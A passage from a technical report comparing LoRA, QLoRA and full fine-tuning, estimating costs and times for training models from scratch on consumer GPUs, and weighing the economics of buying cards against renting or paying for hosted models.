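The two best-known studies seem to disagree. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024), summarized in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), tested Llama 2 7B. Adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning, both when the model continued its general training on new text and when it learned from instructions and answers. Rank 256 closed the gap only for instructions. The changes full fine-tuning made to the weights had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

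Thinking Machines Lab found in 2025 that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized datasets, under two conditions. First, the adapters must cover all the weight matrices in every layer, especially the feed-forward ones, which hold most of the weights. Adapters on attention alone did worse even with as many trained weights. Second, the adapters must be large enough for the data. When the data exceeds their capacity, LoRA learns more slowly than full fine-tuning.

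The second condition explains much of the disagreement, since continued training on general text uses far more data than learning a style. Thinking Machines Lab cites an estimate that a model can store about 2 bits per weight and notes that text typically contains about 1 bit per token that the model couldn't predict. By that measure, the rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-8B has room for about 87 million tokens, and the 5,000 emails contain 5 million. The estimate is crude, but the emails would fit even if it were several times too high.

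Later tests mostly find a small gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues compared them on nine Qwen3 and Llama models and four sets of customer data, with 5,000 examples each. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. In Liu and colleagues' ChunkFT tests with Llama 3 8B, LoRA averaged 43.3 on mathematics and full fine-tuning 44.1. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites a comparison with 10 to 20 repeated runs, in which LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples.

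*Donors and Recipients* (2025) reports an average difference of only 0.04 points between LoRA and full fine-tuning. But it used the same training settings for both, which puts at least one method at a disadvantage because LoRA needs a much higher learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best rate was about 10 times as high as full fine-tuning's, and O'Neill and colleagues found about 33 times (0.001 compared with 0.00003). *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) finds that LoRA is also more sensitive to the learning rate, but preserves more of what the model already knew.

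For most people with one card, the gap between QLoRA and full fine-tuning is too small to matter. O'Neill and colleagues found that larger models reached a lower loss on every dataset, so the memory that full fine-tuning would take is better used for a larger model with QLoRA. Full fine-tuning makes more sense for teaching a model a new language or a large body of technical text.

### What a 4-bit base costs in quality

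QLoRA seems to lose little or no accuracy compared with 16-bit LoRA. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters on two instruction datasets. The average MMLU score was 53.0% with a 16-bit base model, 53.1% with NF4, and 52.2% with an ordinary 4-bit floating-point format. The adapters are trained with the rounded weights in place, so they can make up for some of the rounding. The models are old and MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so the result is weak evidence about long reasoning.

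A model can lose more quality after training. Many people merge the adapter into the base model to get a single file and then quantize that file, which can round away what the adapter learned. For example, if a weight is 0.30, the available values are 0.1 apart, and the adapter adds 0.02, the merged weight of 0.32 rounds back to 0.30. *QA-LoRA* (2023) trains adapters that fit the available 4-bit values. Its models consistently scored higher than QLoRA models that were merged and quantized with GPTQ, and the difference was larger for small models and for 2 or 3 bits. The simplest solution is to keep the adapter as a separate 16-bit file and load it on top of the 4-bit model.

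### Reinforcement learning on one card

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. This method suits tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code.

LoRA works especially well for reinforcement learning because the model gets so little information from each answer's score. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that a score provides about one bit, regardless of the answer's length. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the scores provided about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for that model has 3 million weights, and it learned as well as full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* guide explains how to repeat the experiments with the company's training library.

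LoRA also saves memory, because generation and training can share one frozen base model. But the card still has to generate all the answers, and long ones take a lot of time. The table gives the estimated time for 64 answers from Qwen3-8B on an RTX 5090, assuming training runs at 40% of the rated speed.

| Length of each answer | Generating | Training | Share spent generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 3.5 s | 9.6 s | 27% |
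| 8,192 tokens | 7.3 min | 5.1 min | 59% |

The figure for generating short answers uses Knoop and Holtmann's speed of 4,678 tokens per second. This is optimistic for QLoRA, because they used NVFP4, which also speeds up the arithmetic. With long answers, only about 16 caches fit on the card at once, so the card has to generate the answers in four rounds. The estimate assumes that decode reaches 60% of the speed the bandwidth allows. Uneven answer lengths increase generation's share further, because a few long answers can keep the card running at a small batch size after the others have finished.

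At these speeds, 320,000 answers would take about 18 hours if each were 256 tokens long and 43 days if each were 8,192 tokens long. Reinforcement learning on one card is therefore practical for short answers, but teaching an 8B model to reason at length takes more cards, fewer problems or a smaller model.

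## Can a small lab train a model from scratch on consumer cards?

A single RTX 5090 can train a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch in about 17 days. Repeating Qwen3-8B's training on the same card would take about 670 years, mostly because Alibaba used so much text. Small labs have still trained useful models on gaming cards, and the largest such run described here produced a model about as good as the small Qwen models of 2024.

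### How long training takes

The work follows from a simple rule:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Two of the six operations run the model forward, two pass the error back to the previous layer, and two calculate how the weight should change.

A team at Tsinghua University trained *Puro-2B*, a 2-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using up to 96 RTX 5090s. The rule estimates that this took 1.7 × 10²² operations, and multiplying the hours the cards ran by their recorded speed gives almost the same total. The match is partly luck, because the rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another but counts a lookup table that requires no arithmetic, and in this model the two errors nearly cancel.

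Training time is the number of operations divided by the card's speed. NVIDIA rates the RTX 5090 at 209.5 trillion BF16 operations per second, and the table uses 40% of that as the assumed training speed.

| Model | Tokens | Operations | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 17 days |
| 8 billion parameters | 160 billion | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 2.9 years |
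| Qwen3-8B | 36 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 670 years |

The first two rows use the efficient ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At a fixed ratio, a model with eight times the parameters also needs eight times the text, so training it takes 64 times the computation.

Good software can reach much more than 40% of a card's rated speed. *LLMQ* introduces a training program written for gaming cards, which reached 59% to 81% of the rated BF16 speed on one RTX 4090 and 78% to 85% on an RTX 5060 Ti. LLaMA-Factory, a popular general-purpose program, reached roughly 55% to 65% on the 4090, judging by its speed relative to LLMQ. It fell to about a third with four cards and a 14-billion-parameter model. At 80%, the first job in the table would take about 8 days.

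The next table gives training times calculated from LLMQ's measured speeds, again at 20 tokens per parameter. The measured runs used FP8, which is faster than BF16.

| Parameters | Tokens | RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | RTX 4090 | Four RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 10 billion | 7 days | 2.5 days | 15 hours |
| 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 61 days | 17 days | 5 days |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | 7 months | 66 days | 18 days |
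| 7 billion | 140 billion | 3.2 years | 1 year | 98 days |
| 14 billion | 280 billion | – | 4.4 years | 14 months |

LLMQ can train the 7-billion-parameter model on a 16 GB card because it keeps most of the data structures used in training in system memory. For models of this size, training time is therefore a bigger obstacle than graphics memory.

### Why gaming cards train at half speed

A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products for each result. The card can keep the running total in 16 or 32 bits, but training needs 32 bits. Above 2,048, FP16 can only represent even numbers, so if a card added up 4,096 ones in FP16, one at a time, the total would get stuck at 2,048 because the next sum, 2,049, rounds back down.

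GeForce cards multiply 16-bit matrices at half speed when they add up the products in 32 bits instead of 16. NVIDIA lists the RTX 5090 at 419 trillion FP16 operations per second with 16-bit sums and 209.5 trillion with 32-bit sums, and the RTX 3090 and 4090 also slow by half. BF16 runs only at the lower speed. *Puro-2B* calls the limit artificial and lists the RTX PRO 6000, which uses a slightly fuller version of the RTX 5090's chip, at 503.8 trillion.

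Switching to 16-bit totals is a poor way around the limit. In *Slow fp16 GEMM on 4090*, a thread on the forum for PyTorch, a training library, a user measured 169 trillion operations per second and asked for an option to use 16-bit totals, which would have doubled the speed. A reply warned that 16-bit totals can keep training from converging.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* reported in October 2026 that modders had removed the limit on those three generations of cards. *gpu-unlock* (2026) summarizes user reports that one of the modders' tools raised an RTX 3090 from 75 to 125 trillion BF16 operations per second and made BF16 fine-tuning 25% to 50% faster, but did not speed up FP8 or decoding.

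The table gives the standard speeds with 32-bit totals, in trillions of operations per second. The last column uses the December 2026 prices estimated earlier.

| Card | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Price per trillion BF16 operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090, used | 71 | – | – | $14 |
| RTX 4090 | 165 | 330 | – | – |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 88 | 176 | 703 | $14 |
| RTX 5080 | 113 | 225 | 900 | $16 |
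| RTX 5090 | 210 | 419 | 1,676 | $31 |

The RTX 5090 is the fastest card but costs about twice as much per unit of arithmetic speed as the others. The RTX 5070 Ti and a used RTX 3090 cost the same per unit of BF16 speed, but the 5070 Ti can also train in FP8, so it is the better card for training small models.

### What the four budgets buy

The next table applies the first case, 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, to the earlier budgets. It assumes BF16 at 40% of the rated speed and ideal scaling, so four cards train four times as fast as one. It also assumes that electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the US household average, and that the cards draw their full rated power. The last column spreads the purchase price over three years of nonstop use.

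| Budget | Cards | Price | Time | Electricity | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 × RTX 3090, card only | $1,000 | 49 days | $105 | $45 |
| $2,500 | 1 × RTX 5070 Ti | $2,130 | 40 days | $77 | $77 |
| $7,000 | 4 × RTX 3090 | $7,000 | 12 days | $87 | $78 |
| $15,000 | 8 × RTX 3090, two machines | $14,000 | 6 days | $87 | $78 |
| | 2 × RTX 5090 | $14,200 | 8 days | $48 | $107 |

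If the owner keeps the machine busy, the run costs about $150 to $165 on every budget, so a larger budget makes training faster but not cheaper. But someone who buys four RTX 3090s and trains only one model has spent $7,000 on it.

Ideal scaling is a fair assumption within one machine. In LLMQ's FP8 tests, four RTX 4090s trained 3.6 to 3.9 times as fast as one. The assumption is less realistic for the two machines in the fourth row, which would exchange gradients over a network. The Puro-2B team used a 400-gigabit network, hundreds of times as fast as most home networks, and each card still trained a fifth slower with 96 cards than with 24.

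The RTX 5070 Ti also needs some of the memory savings from the last section, because its 16 GB is slightly too small for this job with standard settings.

### Training in 8 and 4 bits

FP8 training speeds up the large multiplications and leaves the rest of the process in higher precision. For each weight table in a layer, the card does the following:

1. It rounds the weights and their inputs to FP8 just before multiplying them.
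2. It multiplies them, adds up the products in 32 bits and writes the result in BF16.
3. It does the same for the two multiplications of the backward pass.
4. The optimizer then updates a copy of the weights in 16 or 32 bits.

Because of that copy, FP8 saves time but little memory. LLMQ's FP8 mode sometimes needs more memory than BF16, since it has to store rounded and rearranged versions of the tables.

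FP8 comes in two versions. E4M3 uses four bits for the exponent and three for the fraction, while E5M2 uses five and two, which gives it a wider range but coarser steps. Many earlier recipes used E5M2 for gradients because gradients vary widely in size. LLMQ trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens and found that using E4M3 throughout matched BF16 closely, while using E5M2 in the backward pass did slightly worse.

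The scales work much as they do in quantization for inference. LLMQ uses one scale for a whole table, a method that also works on the RTX 40 series. Puro-2B's training used one scale for every 128 activations and one for every block of 128 × 128 weights.

The Puro-2B team measured what this costs in quality by training models of five sizes in both formats. FP8 raised the loss by only 0.003 to 0.004, and the team estimates that 2% more training would make up for it. In return, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained 1.36 times as fast. It could not have doubled its speed, because only 72% of its operations ran in FP8:

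largest possible speedup = 1 ÷ (0.72 ÷ 2 + 0.28) = 1.56

Larger models gain more from FP8 because a smaller share of their computation goes into the vocabulary scores, which stay in BF16. On an RTX 4090, LLMQ's gain rose from 20% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 59% for one with 7 billion.

Only the RTX 40 and 50 series can train in FP8 with this software. The RTX 3090 has to use BF16. AMD's RX 9000 cards support FP8 in hardware, but both teams wrote their software for NVIDIA's cards.

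Four-bit training requires an RTX 50 card. The RTX 5090's rated speed is eight times as high in FP4 as in BF16, but if the same 28% of the work stayed in BF16, the largest possible speedup would be 2.7 times. Ordinary rounding to four bits would turn most small gradients into zero. One remedy is stochastic rounding, in which a value a quarter of the way from one level to the next rounds up a quarter of the time, so the rounded values average to the original. LLMQ also uses stochastic rounding to store optimizer data in BF16.

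NVIDIA researchers showed in 2025 that 4-bit training can work at scale. Using data-center cards, they trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, with some layers in higher precision, and it performed almost as well as an FP8 version. FP8 is still the safer choice for a small lab for now, and the Puro-2B team used it even though its cards support FP4.

### What people have trained on gaming cards

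In *Cramming* (2022), an early test of how far one card could go, Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein gave themselves one day on either a gaming RTX 2080 Ti or one of two workstation cards to train a model like BERT. Google's BERT, released in 2018, has about 110 million parameters and fills in missing words instead of writing text. Their best models scored within a few points of the original BERT on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

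LLMQ reports training 1.5-billion-parameter models on four RTX 4090s, using 10 billion and 30 billion tokens. At the measured speed, the 30-billion-token run would take about five days. The paper estimates that 200 billion tokens would take about five weeks. It reports how closely the FP8 and BF16 runs matched, but gives no test scores for the finished models.

Puro-2B, from August 2026, is far larger. Its first training phase took 10.4 days on 24 RTX 5090s and covered 439 billion tokens, most of them English web text. The second took 7.2 days on 96 cards and covered 960 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code. The two phases used 22,514 card-hours in total. The table compares the resulting model with others that the team tested in the same way, before any training to follow instructions.

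| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average of 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B, cheaper version | 54.8 | 56.0 | 20.7 | 55.5 |
| Puro-2B | 57.4 | 59.7 | 31.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B (2024) | 56.4 | 59.8 | 27.4 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (2024) | 61.6 | 67.7 | 31.7 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (2025) | 65.5 | 76.0 | 51.2 | 65.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B (2025) | 62.2 | 81.7 | 37.8 | 65.9 |

The team puts the cost at $6,900, or $4,400 for the version with half as much text in the second phase. By the same accounting, but with rental prices for data-center cards, SmolLM3-3B would cost $719,000 to reproduce.

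Training the model for $6,900 is a real achievement, but a new lab would need a larger budget. The figure uses a rate of $0.31 per card-hour, which spreads the cost of hardware and electricity over five years, and it leaves out data preparation, failed runs, test runs and the team's time. At the late-November price, 96 RTX 5090s would cost $624,000. Four would cost $26,000 and take about seven months at the speed of the first phase, using roughly $2,200 of electricity.

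Spending more on the same recipe improves the model slowly. The team's fitted curve implies that each doubling of the second phase adds only about one point to the average score. The team gained more by putting the best text in each source near the end, keeping the learning rate steady there, and averaging the weights from six late snapshots. With the same amount of text, this raised the average from 56.0 to 57.8. The team calculates that reaching that score by adding text would have cost 2.4 times as much. But it warns that some test questions may have leaked into the later text, which would exaggerate the gain from reordering.

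### Small runs on rented data-center cards

Two well-known projects are often mentioned alongside these, but both use eight H100s, which most people rent.

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, until its loss on web text falls to a fixed target. Training took 45 minutes on eight H100s when the contest began in 2024, and contestants had cut that to under three minutes by early 2025. An RTX 5090 has a bit more than a fifth of one H100's BF16 speed, so by arithmetic alone a single card would need about two hours for the early 2025 run.

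Nanochat, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in October 2025, covers every step from raw text to a simple chatbot. The basic version has 560 million parameters and trains on 11 billion tokens, which takes about four hours and costs about $100 on rented cards. It scored about 31% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and under 10% on GSM8K. It can hold a simple conversation but gets many facts wrong. By the rule above, an RTX 5090 running at 40% of its rated speed would need about five days to finish the main training run.

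### Training over the internet

Ordinary training exchanges gradients at every update, which is far too much data for a home connection. DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets each participant train alone most of the time:

1. Every participant starts with the same weights and trains on their own text for several hundred steps.
2. Each one calculates how far the weights have moved since the start.
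3. The participants average these changes and apply the average to the shared starting weights, with some momentum from earlier rounds.
4. They all download the result and begin again.

In DeepMind's experiments with eight participants, this worked about as well as exchanging gradients at every step and needed 500 times less communication.

Suppose eight people, each with an RTX 5090 and an upload speed of 100 megabits per second, train a model with 1 billion parameters. Each exchange in BF16 sends about 3.5 GB per person, which takes 280 seconds. If each card processes 131,000 tokens per step, computing a step takes 9.4 seconds.

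| Exchange | Calculating | Exchanging | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 9.4 s | 280 s | 97% |
| Every 500 steps | 78 min | 4.7 min | 6% |

Later versions of DiLoCo further reduce the time lost to communication by sending the weight changes in fewer bits, and by sending one part of the model at a time while the cards keep calculating. In 2024, Prime Intellect used a successor of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens with H100s on three continents.

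These methods reduce communication but not memory use. In the basic version, each participant needs room for the whole model and its optimizer data. By the earlier estimate, a group of RTX 5090 owners could therefore train a model of at most about 1.9 billion parameters with the standard settings, or a larger one by moving data to system memory. Someone also has to deal with participants who drop out, run slowly or send bad results.

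### What small runs are good for

Anyone who just wants a good small model is better off downloading one. Qwen3-1.7B is free and scores higher than Puro-2B on nearly every test the team ran. Training from scratch makes sense when the training itself is the goal, or when no existing model meets the need.

**Research on training methods** is the best use of small training runs. Training a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens takes about two days on an RTX 5090, so one person can compare several methods in a month. Results from small runs sometimes carry over to larger ones. For example, the optimizer Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun. The Puro-2B team used MuonH, a variant of Muon by other researchers, and estimates that it reaches the same loss as Muon with 16% less computation.

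Access to the whole training process also lets researchers run experiments that they couldn't run with a downloaded model. The Puro-2B team tested whether the gain from reordering text and averaging snapshots would survive fine-tuning. After fine-tuning two versions of the model on the same mathematics problems, it found that the version with both changes still scored higher on GSM8K, at 68.7% against 66.9%. But results from small experiments may not hold in longer training runs. The team tested FP8 and the optimizer at 20 tokens per parameter and assumed that the savings would hold at 700.

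**Models for a narrow task** can be very small. In 2023, Microsoft researchers Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained models with fewer than 35 million parameters on simple children's stories, and the models wrote fluent stories of the same kind. A model for a single format, such as chess moves or log files, can also use a much smaller vocabulary than a general model, which saves memory and computation.

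**Distilling or pruning a larger model** reuses training that has already been done. In pruning, the developer removes whole layers or the least useful parts of each layer, then trains the remaining model to recover lost quality. In distillation, the smaller model learns to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the correct token alone. In 2024, NVIDIA's Minitron project used both methods to turn a 15-billion-parameter model into models with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, with up to 40 times fewer training tokens than training from scratch.

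The larger model, or teacher, only has to read the text, so the work is

operations = tokens × (6 × small model's parameters + 2 × teacher's parameters)

Distilling a 4-billion-parameter teacher into a 1-billion-parameter student over 2 billion tokens takes 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about four days on an RTX 5090. A group that plans to train several students can run the teacher once and save its most likely tokens at each position, though the file can become very large.

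## When does buying a card beat renting, paying per token or buying another machine?

Buying a graphics card saves money only if the card runs several hours a day. Someone who chats with a model for an hour in the evening would pay less by renting a card or using a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers and costs a small amount per token. Many people buy a card anyway to keep their data private or to work offline.

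### What an hour of use costs the owner

The cost of owning a card depends on how much value it loses and how many hours it works:

cost per hour = (purchase price − resale value) ÷ hours of use + power × electricity price

The table assumes that the owner keeps the card for three years, sells it for half the purchase price and pays 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. It also assumes that the card draws its full rated power and that the rest of the computer, which the owner already has, draws 150 watts.

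| Hours of use per day | RTX 3090, used ($1,000) | RTX 5090 ($6,500) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.55 | $3.10 |
| 4 | $0.20 | $0.87 |
| 12 | $0.13 | $0.38 |
| 24 | $0.11 | $0.25 |

The resale value is a guess. The RTX 3090 launched at $1,499 in 2020 and still sells for about $1,000, so some cards have held their value much better than the table assumes. But today's prices come from a shortage that may end. Someone who bought an RTX 5090 for $6,500 and could sell it for only $2,000 three years later would lose $4,500, or about $4 a day, whether or not they used the card.

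The same calculation applies to people who bought an RTX 5090 at launch. They paid $2,000, but keeping the card means giving up the several thousand dollars it would sell for now.

### Buying or renting?

Renting makes sense until the owner's savings on rent cover the card's loss of value:

break-even hours = (purchase price − resale value) ÷ (hourly rent − hourly electricity cost)

Hart (2026), in *Gamers' Secret 5 Nvidia GPUs Power Cheap Local LLMs*, gives median rents for October 2026 on Vast.ai, a marketplace where owners rent out their machines. The last two columns show the rent divided by each card's BF16 speed and by its memory bandwidth.

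| Card | Rent per hour | Per 100 trillion operations per second | Per 1,000 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $0.17 | $0.24 | $0.18 |
| RTX 4090 | $0.49 | $0.30 | $0.49 |
| H100 | $3.06 | $0.31 | $0.91 |

These rents are only a rough guide. Hart still prices a new RTX 4090 at its 2022 launch price, so not everything in the article is current. Offers also vary widely, and the cheapest for an RTX 4090 was $0.14 an hour.

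For a used RTX 3090, electricity for the whole computer costs 9 cents an hour, so owning saves 8 cents an hour. The card loses $500 in value, and it takes 6,250 hours of use to recover that. Over three years, this is 5.7 hours a day. Compare a user who needs the card for 100 hours a year with one who runs it for 12 hours a day:

| Three years with an RTX 3090 | Occasional user | Steady user |
|---|---|---|
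| Hours of use | 300 | 13,140 |
| Renting | $51 | $2,234 |
| Owning | $527 | $1,683 |

The steady user saves about $550 by buying, though most of that would disappear if they also had to buy a computer. The occasional user would waste more than $450 by buying. At 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, which Knoop and Holtmann give for businesses in Germany and Italy, running an RTX 3090 at home costs 20 cents an hour in electricity, more than renting one.

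Hart gives no rent for the RTX 5090, so I estimated it from the RTX 4090's. Scaling by arithmetic speed gives $0.62 an hour, and scaling by bandwidth gives $0.87. At those rents, a $6,500 RTX 5090 pays off with four to six hours of use a day. An owner could in principle recover some of the cost by renting out the card when it is idle, but NVIDIA's driver license generally forbids commercial hosting.

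For occasional fine-tuning, a rented H100 is often the best choice. The three cards rent for nearly the same price per unit of arithmetic speed, so a training job costs about the same on each, but the H100 finishes much sooner. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on the 5,000 emails from the earlier example would take about 16 hours on a rented RTX 3090 and cost $2.70. An H100 running at the same share of its rated speed would take a little over an hour and cost about $3.50. Text generation depends on bandwidth, and a rented RTX 3090 does it for a fifth of the H100's price, provided the model fits in its memory.

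Someone who rents has to upload the model and data and set up the software, often for each new machine, and may pay for storage between sessions on top of the hourly price. A ten-minute job can easily need half an hour of preparation.

### How soon does a card pay for itself against hosted models?

Knoop and Holtmann calculated how quickly a small company would recover the price of a card by running its own model instead of paying for a hosted one. Their formula is

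break-even days = hardware cost ÷ (tokens per day × (hosted price − electricity cost per token))

The break-even estimate assumes 30 million tokens a day and January 2026 prices for hosted models. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano cost $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, or about $0.23 per million on average with equal amounts of each. The larger GPT-5 mini averaged $1.13. Compared with GPT-5 nano, a $2,000 RTX 5090 saves $6.84 a day and pays for itself in 292 days.

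The next table repeats the calculation with the December 2026 card prices estimated earlier. The figures are in days.

| Card | Their price | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini | New price | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | $500 | 73 | 15 | $860 | 126 | 25 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | $900 | 132 | 27 | $1,230 | 180 | 36 |
| RTX 5090 | $2,000 | 292 | 59 | $6,500 | 950 | 192 |
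| Two RTX 5090s | $4,000 | 585 | 118 | $13,000 | 1,901 | 384 |

Knoop and Holtmann's abstract gives a break-even time of under four months. Every card achieved that against GPT-5 mini, but only the RTX 5060 Ti did against GPT-5 nano. The GPT-5 mini figures also favor the cards because they use the running costs of Qwen3-8B with short chats. For complex tasks, Knoop and Holtmann name GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B as the local models that come close to GPT-5 mini, and Gemma is several times slower. They also calculate that an RTX 5090 would pay for itself in four days against Claude Opus 4.5, at $15 per million tokens, but few people who need a model of that class could replace it with an 8-billion-parameter one.

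The volume is also high. Knoop and Holtmann describe 30 million tokens a day as moderate use by a small team or department. That is nearly 59,000 exchanges a day, each with 256 tokens in and 256 out. Twenty people typing questions can't generate that many, though programs that work through documents or call a model repeatedly can. At one million tokens a day, the same $2,000 card would take 24 years to pay for itself.

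A single RTX 5090 is too slow for one of their examples, in which a company uses it to process 10 million long-document questions a month for about $290 in electricity. At their measured cost of $0.029 per million output tokens, $290 pays for 10 billion tokens. But the card generates 411 tokens per second on this work, or about 1.1 billion in a 30-day month, which is enough for about 2.1 million answers of 512 tokens. The electricity bill is also too high for one card. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, $290 would run a 3,400-watt load all month, and the card drew 353 watts. The job would take five to ten cards, depending on the length of the answers.

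The hosted bill in that example is too low, though. Knoop and Holtmann put it at $1,900 a month with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model they considered. Ten million prompts of 8,192 tokens contain 82 billion input tokens, which alone would cost about $6,100 at $0.075 per million. Estimates for long documents should count input and output tokens separately.

### The same calculation with prices for open models

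Companies also host open models, often for less than OpenAI charges for its own. In August 2026, the median price for open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters was $0.04 per million input tokens and $0.15 per million output tokens, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis's *Qwen3.8 27B* page. The daily hosted bill is then

hosted bill = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

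At 30 million tokens a day, paying per token costs $2.85 a day for short chats with equal input and output. Questions about documents, with 8,192 tokens in and 512 out, cost $1.39 a day because most of the tokens are input, which is cheaper. The table shows how long each card would take to pay for itself, with electricity at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour and the rest of the machine adding 30% to the card's consumption.

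| Card | Price | Short chats | Document questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | $860 | 308 days | 677 days |
| RTX 5070 Ti | $1,230 | 440 days | 961 days |
| RTX 5090 | $6,500 | 6.3 years | 13.7 years |

A card pays for itself sooner if it is kept much busier. An RTX 5090 used around the clock to answer questions about documents would process about 570 million input tokens and 36 million output tokens a day. The same work would cost $28 a day on hosted models, so the card would pay for itself in about 250 days. An RTX 5070 Ti doing the same kind of work at its own speed would take about 93 days. A company with a constant stream of documents can therefore save money by buying cards, especially cheap ones.

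The median price is probably too low for a model as good as Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index of model quality, against a median of 9 for comparable models. The page listed no paid host for Qwen3.8-27B. At GPT-5 mini's January prices of $0.25 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens, answering document questions on the card instead would save the price of an RTX 5060 Ti in 82 days and of an RTX 5090 in 620.

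Falling prices for hosted models weaken the case for buying a card. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. If hosted prices halve every year, a card's total future savings would equal about 527 days of savings at today's prices. A card that would break even in 308 days at constant prices would then take about 463 days, and one that would need more than 527 days would never pay for itself except through resale. Card owners benefit from better open models, which are free to download, but those models also make hosted tokens cheaper.

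### Why one person rarely saves money

Paying per token can cost less than the electricity to run a card at home, because hosting companies spread their costs over many users in each batch. An RTX 3090 should generate about 40 tokens per second with Qwen3.8-27B at 4.9 bits per weight, assuming it reaches 70% of its theoretical maximum speed. An hour of continuous generation would produce 144,000 tokens and use 9 cents of electricity for the card and computer. The same tokens would cost 2 cents at the median hosted price.

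Adding ten tokens of prompt for every token of answer raises the hosted bill to about 8 cents an hour, so the owner still loses a little money every hour even if the card was free. Counting output alone, generating at home saves money only if the hosted model costs more than about $0.63 per million tokens. At GPT-5 mini's $2.00, the RTX 3090's owner would save about 20 cents an hour and need roughly 2,500 hours to recover $500 in lost value.

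### Machines with large shared memory

In some computers, the processor and graphics chip share one large pool of memory, so they can run models that don't fit on any gaming card. The main choices are AMD's Strix Halo chips, NVIDIA's RTX Spark for Windows computers, NVIDIA's GB10 (the chip in its DGX Spark) and Apple's Macs. Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) lists US store prices from November 28. A Strix Halo machine with 128 GB started at $3,500 and an RTX Spark desktop at $6,000. ASUS listed a GB10 machine at $5,999 but had none in stock, and Dell's was priced at $7,901.

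The cheapest of these costs $27 per gigabyte for a complete computer, compared with $203 per gigabyte for an RTX 5090 alone. But the memory is slow. AMD rates its Ryzen AI Max+ 395, the Strix Halo chip in the $3,500 machine, at 256 GB/s, and the GB10 reads at 273 GB/s, both less than a third of the RTX 3090's speed.

Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) collects speeds that the review site StorageReview measured with Qwen3.8-27B in Q4_K_M. The table compares these speeds, in tokens per second, with the maximum that bandwidth allows. The figures for eight users are totals, and the RTX 3090 row uses the estimates above.

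| Machine | Memory | Price | Bandwidth | Ceiling, one user | Measured, one user | Eight users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strix Halo (GMKtec) | 128 GB | $3,500 | 256 GB/s | 16 | – | – |
| RTX Spark (ASUS) | – | under $6,000 | – | – | 13.1 | 40.0 |
| GB10 (Dell) | 64 GB | under $6,000 | 273 GB/s | 17 | 11.0 | 35.3 |
| Arc Pro B70 desktop (Corsair) | 32 GB | $4,000 | 608 GB/s | 37 | 19.8 | 35.4 |
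| Desktop with a used RTX 3090 | 24 GB | $1,900 | 936 GB/s | 57 | about 40 | – |

StorageReview used different operating systems and software on these machines, and some of the reviews don't give the prompt length, so small differences in speed mean little. Speed for one user still follows bandwidth. The B70 was nearly twice as fast as the GB10, and a machine with a used RTX 3090 should be faster than either at a much lower price. More memory doesn't increase speed once the model fits. A 128 GB version of Dell's machine reached 11.2 tokens per second, almost the same as the 64 GB version.

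Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model, is a poor match for the DGX Spark and Strix Halo. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* notes that mixture-of-experts models tend to suit these machines better. Generating a token with Qwen3-30B-A3B requires reading only about 1.8 GB at 4.9 bits per weight, which puts the ceiling at about 150 tokens per second on the DGX Spark's GB10 chip. The machines also have room for much larger mixture-of-experts models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which takes about 65 GB but uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. Running it on gaming cards would require at least three RTX 3090s, plus a power supply and motherboard that can support them.

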